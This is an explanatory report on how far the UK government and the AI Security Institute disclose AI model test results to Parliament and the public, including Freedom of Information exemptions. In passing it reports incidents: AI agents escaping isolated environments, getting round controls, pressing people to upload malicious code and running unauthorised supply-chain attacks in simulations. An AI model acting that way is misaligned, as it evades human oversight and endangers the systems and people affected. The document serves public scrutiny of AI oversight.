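MPs first asked for a proper account of AISI's tests in May 2024, when the institute was six months old. In *Governance of AI*, published shortly before a general election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to disclose which models AISI had tested and what it had found. The committee also asked whether AISI had requested changes to make the models safer, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Of the six parts of a finding, the committee asked for the model's name and the headline result, and touched on what the developer changed. It did not ask for the exact weaknesses, which the government has most reason to withhold.

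The committee was worried that AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was responding to a Politico story. In a press release carried by WiredGov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. The prospect of being named would have given companies a reason to cooperate even though no law required them to.

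The new Labour government replied in January 2025. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, summarises the main commitments in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers.

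These commitments responded to the committee's worry about access, but they did not answer its questions about tests or include any information about which models AISI had examined and what it found. The government said the purpose of the statutory footing was to help AISI work with companies, and did not describe it as a way to give Parliament more information.

By the time of the reply, AISI had partly answered the committee by publishing evaluations of two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. But the committee wanted an account of all the tests, so that it could also see where companies had refused AISI access. Such accounts never became standing practice. A year after the reply, Narayan would not tell an MP which companies had given AISI access, so MPs could not work out which had not.

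### What ministers have disclosed since

The table shows how much ministers and their department have told Parliament about AISI's testing since October 2025.

| Date | Occasion | What Parliament learned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Written answer | AISI had tested over 30 models |
| January 2026 | Answer on early access to models from four companies | No "running commentary" |
| April 2026 | Written answer | AISI had tested over 30 models |
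| June 2026 | Statement in the House of Lords | AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release |
| July 2026 | DSIT's annual report | AISI had tested more than 30 models |
| September 2026 | Written statement | How fast models were improving at hacking tasks; AISI had had an incident of its own |

Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that AISI had tested "over 30" models, the same figure he had given six months earlier. DSIT used it again in July, for the year that ended in March. AISI could have tested one more model in that time, or nine, and the figure would still have been true. An exact number for each year would let MPs see whether testing was keeping up with the companies' releases, without identifying any model.

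The January refusal, on grounds of commercial and security sensitivity, is hard to reconcile with the June statement. Narayan himself also praised AISI in the Commons for its pre-release work with all the frontier companies, including on Mythos. If the identity of a tested model were sensitive in itself, neither minister should have disclosed it.

There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic's models had already attracted wide attention when ministers mentioned them, and the company may have agreed to the disclosures. The January question covered the latest models from four companies, some of which might have objected. But ministers did not announce a rule based on publicity or company consent, so an MP who asks about the next model cannot predict the answer. Both disclosures also made AISI look successful. A minister who can name a model when AISI had access, and cite sensitivity when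 it did not, can give Parliament a flattering picture without saying anything false.

A simple rule would remove most of that discretion. For example, ministers could name every model that AISI tested before release, three months after its launch. Larkfield's rivals would learn nothing useful about Tern 2 from that, and an MP could compare the list with the models on sale to see which are missing.

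### The letters and the statement of September 2026

In September, MPs wrote to the government asking for more information. They were prompted by a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond what their operators intended.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a list of questions. She asked about the reporting requirements for such incidents, what the government made of the attack on Hugging Face, what it had discussed with developers about containing their systems, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

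Three days later Narayan made a written statement to both Houses that addressed some of the same issues, though it was not a reply to Onwurah. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported incidents. Agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to reach, and tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code. In one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. He added that all the incidents arose in testing or development environments, some misconfigured, and that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

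He also gave a result from AISI's tests, published in May. The length of hacking task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. This finding is useful to MPs, and Narayan could give it without naming a model or describing any task.

The statement is less useful on the incidents themselves. Narayan listed what agents had done "across the reported incidents" but mostly did not say whose agents had done what. For example, he said that one agent had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, but not which organisation was running it. On AISI's own incident, he disclosed that staff had deliberately enabled internet access, and that AISI had stopped the activity, investigated and published the results. To find out what had happened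 in that case, MPs had to read the report AISI had put on its website a month earlier.

Narayan left two of Onwurah's questions unanswered. He described no requirement for an AI developer to report an incident, and he did not say whether voluntary commitments were still enough. He said the government would consider strengthening protections for autonomous systems through its cyber-security framework, a code of practice or technical guidance. Because the statement was written, MPs could not question him about it immediately, as they can when a minister makes a statement in the chamber.

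On the same day, Byrne complained in a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that AISI's staff had been slow even to arrange a meeting. He wrote that his committee had asked for time with AISI in July and that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. When a date came, it fell during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote, and he asked for an answer by 15 September.

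The break-up of DSIT in July probably explains some of the delay, since AISI was changing departments at the time. Its staff had also been investigating their own incident. But the episode shows how little a committee's formal powers matter in everyday dealings. Byrne published a letter and copied it to the minister, without threatening to summon anyone.

That month MPs also had to rely on the press for information about AISI. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". If there had been a duty to report refusals, MPs could have learned from a minister that the model had been withheld and asked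 why straight away.

Byrne tried again on 16 September, this time with a letter to Narayan about regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He had published an article in the Times, and he enclosed a copy. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them. He did not mention that AISI was then without two of Anthropic's newest models. He may have had no reason to, since Byrne's letter was about regulation, but the story about the White House's request broke the day after he replied.

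The committee got its hearing on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and answered questions about how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. Questioning the companies before AISI gave MPs a way round some of the secrecy, because a company is free to describe its own dealings with AISI even when ministers won't.

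### Guardrails for growth

Five weeks later the committee published its report on AI safety and security. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers could not dismiss the criticism as coming from the opposition.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but thought that the system around it was too weak. Voluntary cooperation, it argued, does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or that companies will disclose incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee made recommendations under each of the ten gaps it had identified, and four of those gaps bear closely on AISI:

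| Subject | The gap the committee identified | What AISI has now |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No statutory power to obtain models | Voluntary agreements |
| Incident reporting | No mandatory reporting | What companies choose to disclose |
| Verification | No independent check on companies' safety claims | Tests of the models it receives |
| Power to act | No power to restrict or halt deployment | Advice to developers and ministers |

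The committee distinguished measuring a risk from deciding whether society should accept it. It argued that the government must make that decision, informed by research and answerable to Parliament. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. If AISI enforced that duty as well as carrying out tests, companies would have more reason to be guarded with its scientists, so there is a practical case for giving enforcement to a separate body.

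The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already raised the subject in September. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) reported that the committee's 20 recommendations would require due diligence from both developers and the organisations that use their systems. Rijo also asked whether ministers would back a statutory regulator.

Suppose the disagreement the committee raised between AISI and a company happened today. AISI concludes that Tern 2 could help criminals break into hospital networks, but Larkfield's own team thinks the risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model. AISI can tell ministers, but they have no specific power to stop the release, and nobody has to tell Parliament about the disagreement. Even if ministers had the power to halt deployment, Parliament might still not find out, because ministers could decide in private not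 to use it.

None of the ten gaps concerns what AISI should report to MPs, even though the committee had spent two months trying to meet AISI's staff. The omission is understandable in a report about the dangers of AI, but ministers could accept all ten and still give Parliament no regular account of AISI's tests.

The government has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply is due by about 18 January 2027. It does not have to accept any recommendation, and it can respond to a request for information with a promise about something else, as it did in its January 2025 reply.

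### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most direct warning reached MPs because the Prime Minister chose to read from it. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham the day before he appeared before the Liaison Committee. The committee consists of the chairs of the other select committees and questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Byrne, one of the chairs, asked how the government would respond to companies using AI to improve AI.

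According to the transcript Byrne posted, Burnham read out two passages. In the first, the directors described the use of AI to build new models and said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. They did not rule out recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that the consequences could be serious. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain" about it.

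Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter, according to his office's press release, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His office put the four-page letter online at 3.24 that afternoon, ten minutes after the press release, and AISI posted it on its own website the same day. That evening his office also published a two-page letter to the committee about AI, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). MPs had the warning within about a day of the Prime Minister receiving it, far sooner than most advice to ministers reaches them.

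But the passages Burnham read out contain a judgement without the measurements behind it. If some of the evidence came from confidential tests of unreleased models, MPs have to take the directors' interpretation on trust.

Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Governments and the public should know about the risks. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. And AI should be used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

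The second principle, transparency, matters most here. Its official wording is that governments and citizens should be "told about the risks", and that developers should share what they know and report incidents quickly. If one of Larkfield's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company's network, the principle would require Larkfield to report it quickly. No general rule in Britain now requires this of AI developers.

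It is less clear what the principle would require of AISI, because the wording does not say who must tell the public. On a narrow reading, AISI could satisfy it with an occasional report on trends that named no company. A broader reading would require AISI to name Tern 2 and publish the main risks it found in the model. Neither reading would require it to release the prompts that defeated Tern 2's safeguards.

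The third principle has a similar weakness, because independent experts inside a company may see a great deal, but the public learns only what the company lets them publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies and that some people in the industry were saying that intervention was needed.

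AISI is also to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which will give outsiders something specific to examine. But Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Cabinet committees meet in private and governments do not normally publish their papers, so AISI's future warnings may go to a body that MPs seldom hear from.

### What became of the AI bill

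The principles are not law. The day after Burnham spoke, Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government had still not confirmed any new AI legislation.

Labour had promised binding regulation for more than two years. Its 2024 election manifesto included it for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the January 2025 reply promised a consultation soon. By that summer, ministers sounded less certain. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, technology minister Feryal Clark's written answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), began with the opportunities of AI and the government's view that existing regulators should oversee most systems at the point of use.

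The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, less than three weeks after his department's committee had called for legislation. He argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

Reynolds's fear is plausible, because most of the leading companies are American, Britain is a small part of their market, and AISI has already had its access suddenly interrupted. But that interruption came at the request of the White House, while Britain had no AI law, so not having a law doesn't guarantee access either.

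Parliament is still considering a narrower measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require operators of essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack. Larkfield would not have to report the escape, because the Bill's reporting rules are for organisations that suffer attacks.

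Reynolds's objection to duties on companies is a much weaker argument against a reporting duty on AISI, which is part of his own government. Parliament could require AISI to report to it each year which released models it had tested, when it tested them and which requests for access developers had refused. A company might dislike being named for refusing, but it could avoid that by cooperating, and no other country would have to pass the same law. Ministers could also start publishing this information immediately, without an Act.

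## How would a freedom of information request for test results be decided?

Anyone can ask to see AISI's records under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*. The Act requires a public authority to say whether it holds the requested information and, if it does, to hand it over. Both duties have exceptions, and officials could use at least eight of them against a request for test results. The outcome would depend on which part of a finding the requester asks for, and when.

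### The stages of a request

The request must be in writing and include the requester's name, an address for the reply and a description of the information. An email is enough, and the requester need not give a reason. AISI is not a public authority in its own right, so requests go to its parent department, which has been the Cabinet Office since the UK government reorganised Whitehall in July 2026. (ARIA, the research funding agency, is outside the Freedom of Information Act.) The department must reply promptly, and within 20 working days unless it needs longer to weigh the public interest.

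Officials then search for the information, but they only have to look for what they already hold. A government department can refuse if the search would cost more than £600, which is 24 hours of work at £25 an hour. DSIT cited this limit over Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history, which mixed his personal and official use. In April 2025 DSIT refused to supply four other ministers' exchanges with AI systems because the request was too burdensome. A request for everything AISI holds on a model would also risk refusal, so asking for one report is safer.

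Officials may refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a record if even admitting that it exists would disclose a secret. The guidance *How do you apply section 41?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, gives the example of a council that receives reports about adults at risk of abuse. The council should normally tell a requester how many reports it received over three years. But if the requester asks how many came from two named charities, it can refuse to say whether it has any, because the answer might reveal that those charities had reported something.

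If officials confirm that they hold the information, they can withhold it only under an exemption. Some exemptions are absolute and require no public interest test. The rest are qualified, so officials must carry out the test before they refuse a request.

A requester who disagrees with a refusal can ask the department to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner, whose staff can read the withheld material. Either side has 28 days to appeal against the Commissioner's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, and can appeal further to the Upper Tribunal only on points of law. According to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*, the Commissioner's office planned to complete its change into an Information Commission in 2026.

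A Cabinet minister or the Attorney General can also veto a decision against a government department by signing a certificate within 20 working days and laying it before Parliament. In 2012 the Attorney General vetoed the Upper Tribunal's order to release Prince Charles's letters to ministers. The Court of Appeal quashed his certificate in 2014 and the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in 2015, so a minister can no longer use the veto merely because they disagree with how a court weighed the evidence. For test results, a minister might prefer to certify that national security requires secrecy. That certificate is hard to challenge, but the department must still apply the public interest test.

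### A request that took 300 days

One request to DSIT went through most of these stages. It concerned the National Security Online Information Team, a unit that tracks disinformation and was then part of the department. The requester wanted the reports about the general election that the unit and its contractor, Crisp Thinking, had written in one week of June 2024. He also asked how often the unit had referred posts to social media companies that month. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) gives the dates.

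| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The requester wrote to DSIT. |
| 30 January | DSIT said that the unit had written no reports that week and had deleted all but one of the contractor's under its retention policy. It withheld the remaining report and the June figure on national security grounds. |
| 3 February | The requester asked for an internal review. |
| 1 April | DSIT, replying late, upheld its own refusal. |
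| 3 April | The requester complained to the Commissioner. |
| 24 October | DSIT released the report with redactions, and the June figure, which was ten. |
| 11 November | The Commissioner upheld the redactions. |

In April DSIT told the requester that releasing any part of the report would compromise national security, and that disclosing the number of referrals might help hostile states. By October it had released the number and a redacted version of the report. The Commissioner's investigation led officials to reconsider without being ordered to, so a department's first refusal is a poor guide to what it needs to protect.

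The Commissioner read the full report before deciding on the redactions. The exemption covers information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security, and the Commissioner interprets "must" as "reasonably necessary". There must be a real possibility of harm, but the harm need not be direct or immediate. DSIT argued that the remaining passages would show hostile states how the unit monitored platforms and decided which posts were harmful. It made some of its other arguments in confidence, so the requester could not answer them.

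On the public interest, the Commissioner thought that releasing the rest of the report had partly met the need for openness, and that the existence of DSIT and the unit gave the public some reassurance. The second point is weak, because a unit's existence is no evidence that it works well. Officials could use the same reasoning to treat AISI's existence as a reason not to publish its results.

DSIT also argued that social media companies cooperate voluntarily and might stop if it disclosed its assessments of their platforms. Ministers could make the same argument about AI developers, but the decision gives that argument only limited support because the Commissioner did not rule on it separately. The ICO lists the case as under appeal.

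### The exemptions that matter

| Section | What it protects | Absolute? | A possible use by AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research that someone intends to publish, if early release would harm the programme or those involved | No | Results that AISI is still writing up |
| 23 | Information from or about security bodies named in the Act, such as MI5 and GCHQ | Yes | A test task that GCHQ supplied |
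| 24 | National security | No | Prompts that would help an attacker |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they gave in confidence | No | Results that CAISI shared |
| 35 | The making of government policy | No | A paper advising ministers on an AI bill |
| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs, if a minister reasonably believes that disclosure would cause harm | No, except for information held by Parliament | Candid discussions with a developer |
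| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Yes | A developer's account of its safeguards |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | No | The launch date of a new model |

Parliament added section 22A in the *Intellectual Property Act 2014*. The section seems well suited to AISI's research, but it applies only while the research continues with a view to publication, so it doesn't cover a test that AISI never intends to publish. The law firm CMS, in *Withholding Information with a view to Future Publication*, concludes from the ICO's guidance that withholding may be harder when no publication date is set.

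Officials can withhold information under section 23 without showing that disclosure would cause harm. They could withhold even a trivial paragraph of an AISI report if GCHQ had supplied it. The National Archives relied on the exemption when someone asked about the review of old intelligence records. AISI is not one of the security bodies listed in section 23, so its own results don't qualify just because they concern hacking or weapons.

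Section 35 doesn't require harm either, but its limits favour people who want test results. When officials weigh the public interest, they must give particular regard to disclosing facts that informed a decision. Once ministers have decided on a policy, the exemption no longer covers the statistics behind it. AISI's scores are probably statistics in this sense, but its recommendations are not.

Section 36 depends on a minister's opinion, but the opinion does not decide the outcome. The Upper Tribunal has held that tribunals must give it appropriate consideration, not deference. In that case the opinion was very brief and gave little reasoning, and the Upper Tribunal agreed that it deserved very limited weight.

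### Why confidence still involves the public interest

Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but the public interest still affects whether a disclosure counts as a breach of confidence. According to the ICO's *What does FOIA say?*, the exemption applies only if the authority obtained the information from someone else and disclosing it would be a breach of confidence for which somebody could sue. The ICO adds that the person suing must be likely to win.

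Courts use a three-part test from a 1969 case, *Coco v Clark*. The information must be confidential, it must have been supplied in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and its use must be unauthorised, normally to the detriment of the person who supplied it. Even if all three parts are met, the defendant can still argue that disclosure was in the public interest. If the Cabinet Office would win on that defence, the developer's claim would fail and the exemption does not apply. The ICO therefore told authorities, in *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017), to consider the defence before refusing a request.

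It is harder for a requester to win this weighing under section 41 than under a qualified exemption. According to a tribunal decision published by The National Archives, the weighing starts from a presumption in favour of confidentiality, and purely private interests can count against disclosure. Under a qualified exemption, officials may withhold information only if the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for disclosure. Under section 41, they must release it only if the case for disclosure is stronger, and the case for secrecy can include the developer's private interests. If the two cases are equally strong, the information is disclosed under a qualified exemption but kept secret under section 41.

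If Larkfield told AISI in confidence that Tern 2 sometimes showed users one another's conversations, and that the company planned to launch it anyway, the public interest defence would be strong. The defence would be weak if Larkfield had told AISI how it filtered its training data, because the public would have little use for information that could greatly help Larkfield's rivals.

### Decisions on asylum tools and meetings with Amazon

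The closest real case to a request for AISI's results concerns two AI tools that the Home Office piloted on asylum cases. One summarises interview transcripts and the other searches policy documents about applicants' home countries. The Home Office refused a request for the evaluation of the pilots. In June 2026 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could rely on section 35, because the information related to making policy, and on section 41.

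The Home Office had already published some information in a summary, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that specialists had rejected 9% of the AI's interview summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

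*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that argues the tools could be unlawful, reports that the search tool was in full use by July 2025 and the summary tool by April 2026. Both tools were therefore already in use when the Commissioner accepted an exemption for policy-making. But the Commissioner judges the public interest as it stood when the department answered the request, which may have been before the summary tool was in use.

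AISI would find section 35 harder to use than the Home Office would. The Home Office was testing tools for its own use, and whether to adopt them was a government decision, but Larkfield decides whether to release Tern 2. A test report would be part of policy-making only if ministers were using it for a decision of their own, such as what to put in a bill. Section 41 would also cover less of an AISI report than officials might like, because it protects what other people told them but generally not what they found out themselves.

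Two other decisions concerned the government's dealings with Amazon. In September 2024 someone asked DSIT about ministers' meetings with the company over an £8 billion investment by its cloud computing business. DSIT disclosed some of the information within a month, in *Response* (2024). In December 2025, more than 14 months after the request, the ICO upheld DSIT's use of section 36 and section 43 (commercial interests) to withhold the rest.

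The Treasury received a similar request about the same investment and relied on section 35, where DSIT had used section 36. The ICO upheld this too in January 2026, after the Treasury had released more material at internal review and again during the investigation. These decisions suggest that notes of AISI's meetings with a developer would be hard to obtain. A test report differs because it mostly records measurements rather than what each side said in private.

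### A request for the report on Tern 2

Suppose that three weeks before Larkfield launches its model Tern 2, a journalist hears that AISI is testing it and emails the Cabinet Office that day to ask for the report. The department has 20 working days, or four weeks, to reply, so it could lawfully wait until after the launch, when its case for secrecy would be weaker. No tribunal appears to have ruled on a request like this, so any prediction must rest on the Act and on decisions about other subjects.

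Because the journalist has named both the model and the test, even a reply that AISI held the report but would not release it would confirm the first two parts of the finding. Before the launch, the Cabinet Office would probably refuse to confirm or deny that it held anything, and the Commissioner would probably agree. The Court of Appeal decided in 2014 that the names of companies seeking licences to export to Iran could be confidential information, and Larkfield could argue the same about its name and plans. The journalist would learn nothing about the other four parts from such a refusal. He would do better to ask how many pre-deployment evaluations AISI had run that month, because that question would not identify any company.

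After the launch, Tern 2's existence is public, and the government has undermined the claim that naming a tested model does harm. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson told Kelly that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. A refusal to confirm or deny works only if officials give the same answer whether or not a test took place, which they can't do if they choose to announce some tests.

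However, a past disclosure doesn't mean that everything else must be released. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a case about reports by a Home Office unit, the Commissioner conceded that the titles of 26 reports were not exempt because the Home Office had already released them, but defended withholding the other titles and the contents of every report. By the same reasoning, officials could hardly refuse to confirm the GPT-6 Astra test, but they could still argue that Tern 2 was different.

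If Larkfield had announced the test itself, the Cabinet Office would have had to admit to holding the report. AISI produced the headline result, Tern 2's score on the hacking tasks, so section 41 would not normally cover it. Before the launch, officials could argue that the score reveals something about a model that Larkfield lent them in confidence. The ICO accepts that section 41 can cover an authority's own analysis if it would reveal what someone else supplied, as a hospital's account of a patient's treatment might. Section 43 would also help officials, because releasing the score would let rivals learn how good Tern 2 was before it went on sale.

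Both arguments are much weaker after the launch, when any customer can test the model. A bad result might still reduce Larkfield's sales, but buyers have a strong interest in knowing about it. Officials would also struggle to argue that publishing it would frighten developers away, since the AI Security Institute itself reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Officials would probably have to release the score for Tern 2.

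Officials would probably release part of the method. They could disclose the number of attempts and the hours specialists spent, because neither would help anyone cheat on the tests. They have good reason to withhold the tasks, since a developer could train a model on them, and could rely on sections 24, 36 and perhaps 22A to do so. The model's launch makes little difference to this, because AISI may want to use the same tasks on the next model. Once AISI has retired the tasks, there is much less reason to keep them secret.

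Disclosing the exact weaknesses becomes more dangerous after the launch. In March only a few people can use Tern 2, but in April anyone with an account could try the two sequences of prompts that defeat its safeguards. Section 24 would protect the prompts, and so might section 31, a qualified exemption for information that would help criminals. After Larkfield fixes the flaw, officials would have to show that the prompts still worked on other models or pointed towards new attacks, which they often could.

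Section 41 gives the strongest protection to the details of what Larkfield changed, because AISI knows them only from the company. The duty of confidence continues after the launch, but Larkfield can end it by agreeing to disclosure or publishing the details. Developers do sometimes publish. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their work with it. If AISI retested the prompts and found that one no longer worked, that would be its own finding, and officials could release it without describing the new filter.

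| Part of the finding | Before launch | After launch, before a fix | After a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Refuse to confirm or deny, unless Larkfield has announced it | Disclose | Disclose |
| Which model AISI tested | Refuse to confirm or deny, unless Larkfield has announced it | Disclose | Disclose |
| The headline result | Withhold | Probably disclose | Disclose |
| The method | Disclose an outline at most | Disclose an outline, withhold live tasks | The same, until AISI retires the tasks |
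| The exact weaknesses | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold if they threaten other models |
| What the developer changed | Withhold | Withhold | Disclose that AISI found the flaw fixed, withhold the details |

If the Cabinet Office refused before the launch, the journalist would do better to send a new request afterwards than to rely on an appeal. The Commissioner would judge the refusal by the circumstances in March and might take most of a year to decide.

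### Asking for the access agreement instead

A request for AISI's contract with Larkfield might succeed where a request for the report failed. Section 41 covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else, and the ICO advises that contract terms do not usually count as obtained, because both sides agreed them.

Tribunals have applied this rule strictly. In 2008 the Department of Health argued that it had obtained an entire contract from its supplier, but the tribunal found that officials had reviewed the drafts and suggested substantive changes. In an earlier case, Derry City Council had no formal contract with Ryanair, only a fax from the airline marked "private and confidential". The two had done business on the terms in the fax, so the tribunal treated it as a contract. The rule has exceptions for information such as a company's technical secrets and its negotiating position.

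Without section 41, officials would have to rely mainly on qualified exemptions such as sections 24 and 43. They might have good reason to withhold a clause describing how AISI's staff connect to Larkfield's computers. The harm from disclosing how long AISI must keep a result secret, or whether Larkfield can strike out passages, is less clear. The government has already published one term of this kind, the "priority technical access" in DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. DSIT's accounts also confirm that access agreements with the major developers exist, so officials could not easily refuse to say whether they hold any.

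### What people have asked about AISI

There appears to be no published response or decision on a request for AISI's test results or access agreements. In the United States, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's voluntary AI testing framework, but the White House still withheld key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

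The published British responses that mention AISI are about its administration. In September 2024 someone asked who could attend a conference AISI was holding in San Francisco and what it would cost. DSIT replied within a week. It described the intended audience and said it had not settled the budget for AISI's attendance, but withheld the invitees' names as personal data. The requester asked the next day for the names of the invitees' organisations instead, and DSIT recorded the outcome of this second request as "Information disclosed".

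Another requester asked for the interests that Matt Clifford had declared for his role at AISI. On the day it replied, DSIT published a declaration on the government's website, leaving out some sensitive personal details. It then told the requester that the declaration was technically exempt under section 21, an absolute exemption for information that people can already get elsewhere.

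## What has the AI Security Institute published, and what has it held back?

No law obliges AISI to publish its findings, but by late October 2026 its blog listed nearly 100 posts. Most describe research methods, software or partnerships. Only nine have a title or summary that names an AI model AISI had tested, and it published six of those after the start of April 2026. AISI named no models in its first results.

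### Five models with colour names

AISI (2024) published the results of its tests on five language models on 20 May 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. The public was already using the models, which AISI called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes the findings as "headline results" from an exercise in April. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the models came from "major labs", but that it was unknown which models they were or whether AISI had the latest versions.

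AISI disclosed more about the method. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that AISI gave the models more than 600 private, expert-written questions on biology and chemistry. It compared their answers with those of human experts, who had web search and up to an hour. Three models did about as well as the experts, one did slightly worse, and the fifth gave many incomplete answers. One model, Purple, beat the experts on some topics.

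AISI had little reason to withhold the models' names. The models were already on sale, so naming them could not have revealed a launch, and a score on a biology test does not help anyone make a weapon. AISI more likely withheld the names because it was six months old, still struggling to get early access to models, and reluctant to embarrass the companies it depended on.

The colours at least let readers follow one model from test to test. Someone who read that Purple scored well on biology could look up its results on other tests. Readers can't do this with AISI's later pooled results.

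### Two joint reports with the United States

AISI first named the models it had tested in two joint reports with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. They published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both reports covered hacking, biology and software development, and compared the new model with earlier ones. They included the headline results and much of the method. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered safeguards, but left out the prompts that defeated them.

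Both institutes called these pre-deployment evaluations because they ran the tests before the models were released, but they published the results afterwards. Anthropic released its model on 22 October, four weeks before the report on it, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before the one on o1. The developers could use the findings when deciding whether to launch, but the findings were not yet available to the first customers.

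AISI went 11 months without naming another model in the title or summary of a post. On 26 November 2025 it published tests of whether three Claude models would act against their users' intentions. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Three weeks later, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. AISI pooled the results and went back to leaving out names. It wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

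| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Systems in which AISI found vulnerabilities | – | All those it had tested |

The first row attracted attention because a model that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to shut down. But the 60% is a success rate on simplified tasks that AISI set, not the chance that a model would escape. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

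Readers can check some of AISI's numbers because it published its baselines. It reported that models now exceed its expert baseline in biology and chemistry by up to 60%. People with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that beat them by 60% would score about 61% (1.6 × 38%). Without the baseline, readers might have thought such a model got nearly everything right.

Pooled results are good evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By September 2026, Narayan was telling MPs that it was doubling every five months. Ministers can use these figures to plan without knowing who made which model.

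They are much less useful for judging companies. The lines on the report's charts follow the best result so far. Suppose four companies release models in turn, and the models score 10%, 50%, 20% and 60% on a test of a dangerous skill. The line rises from 10% to 50%, stays flat, and then rises to 60%. It correctly shows that the most capable model has become more dangerous, but not that the third company's model was much less dangerous than the second's.

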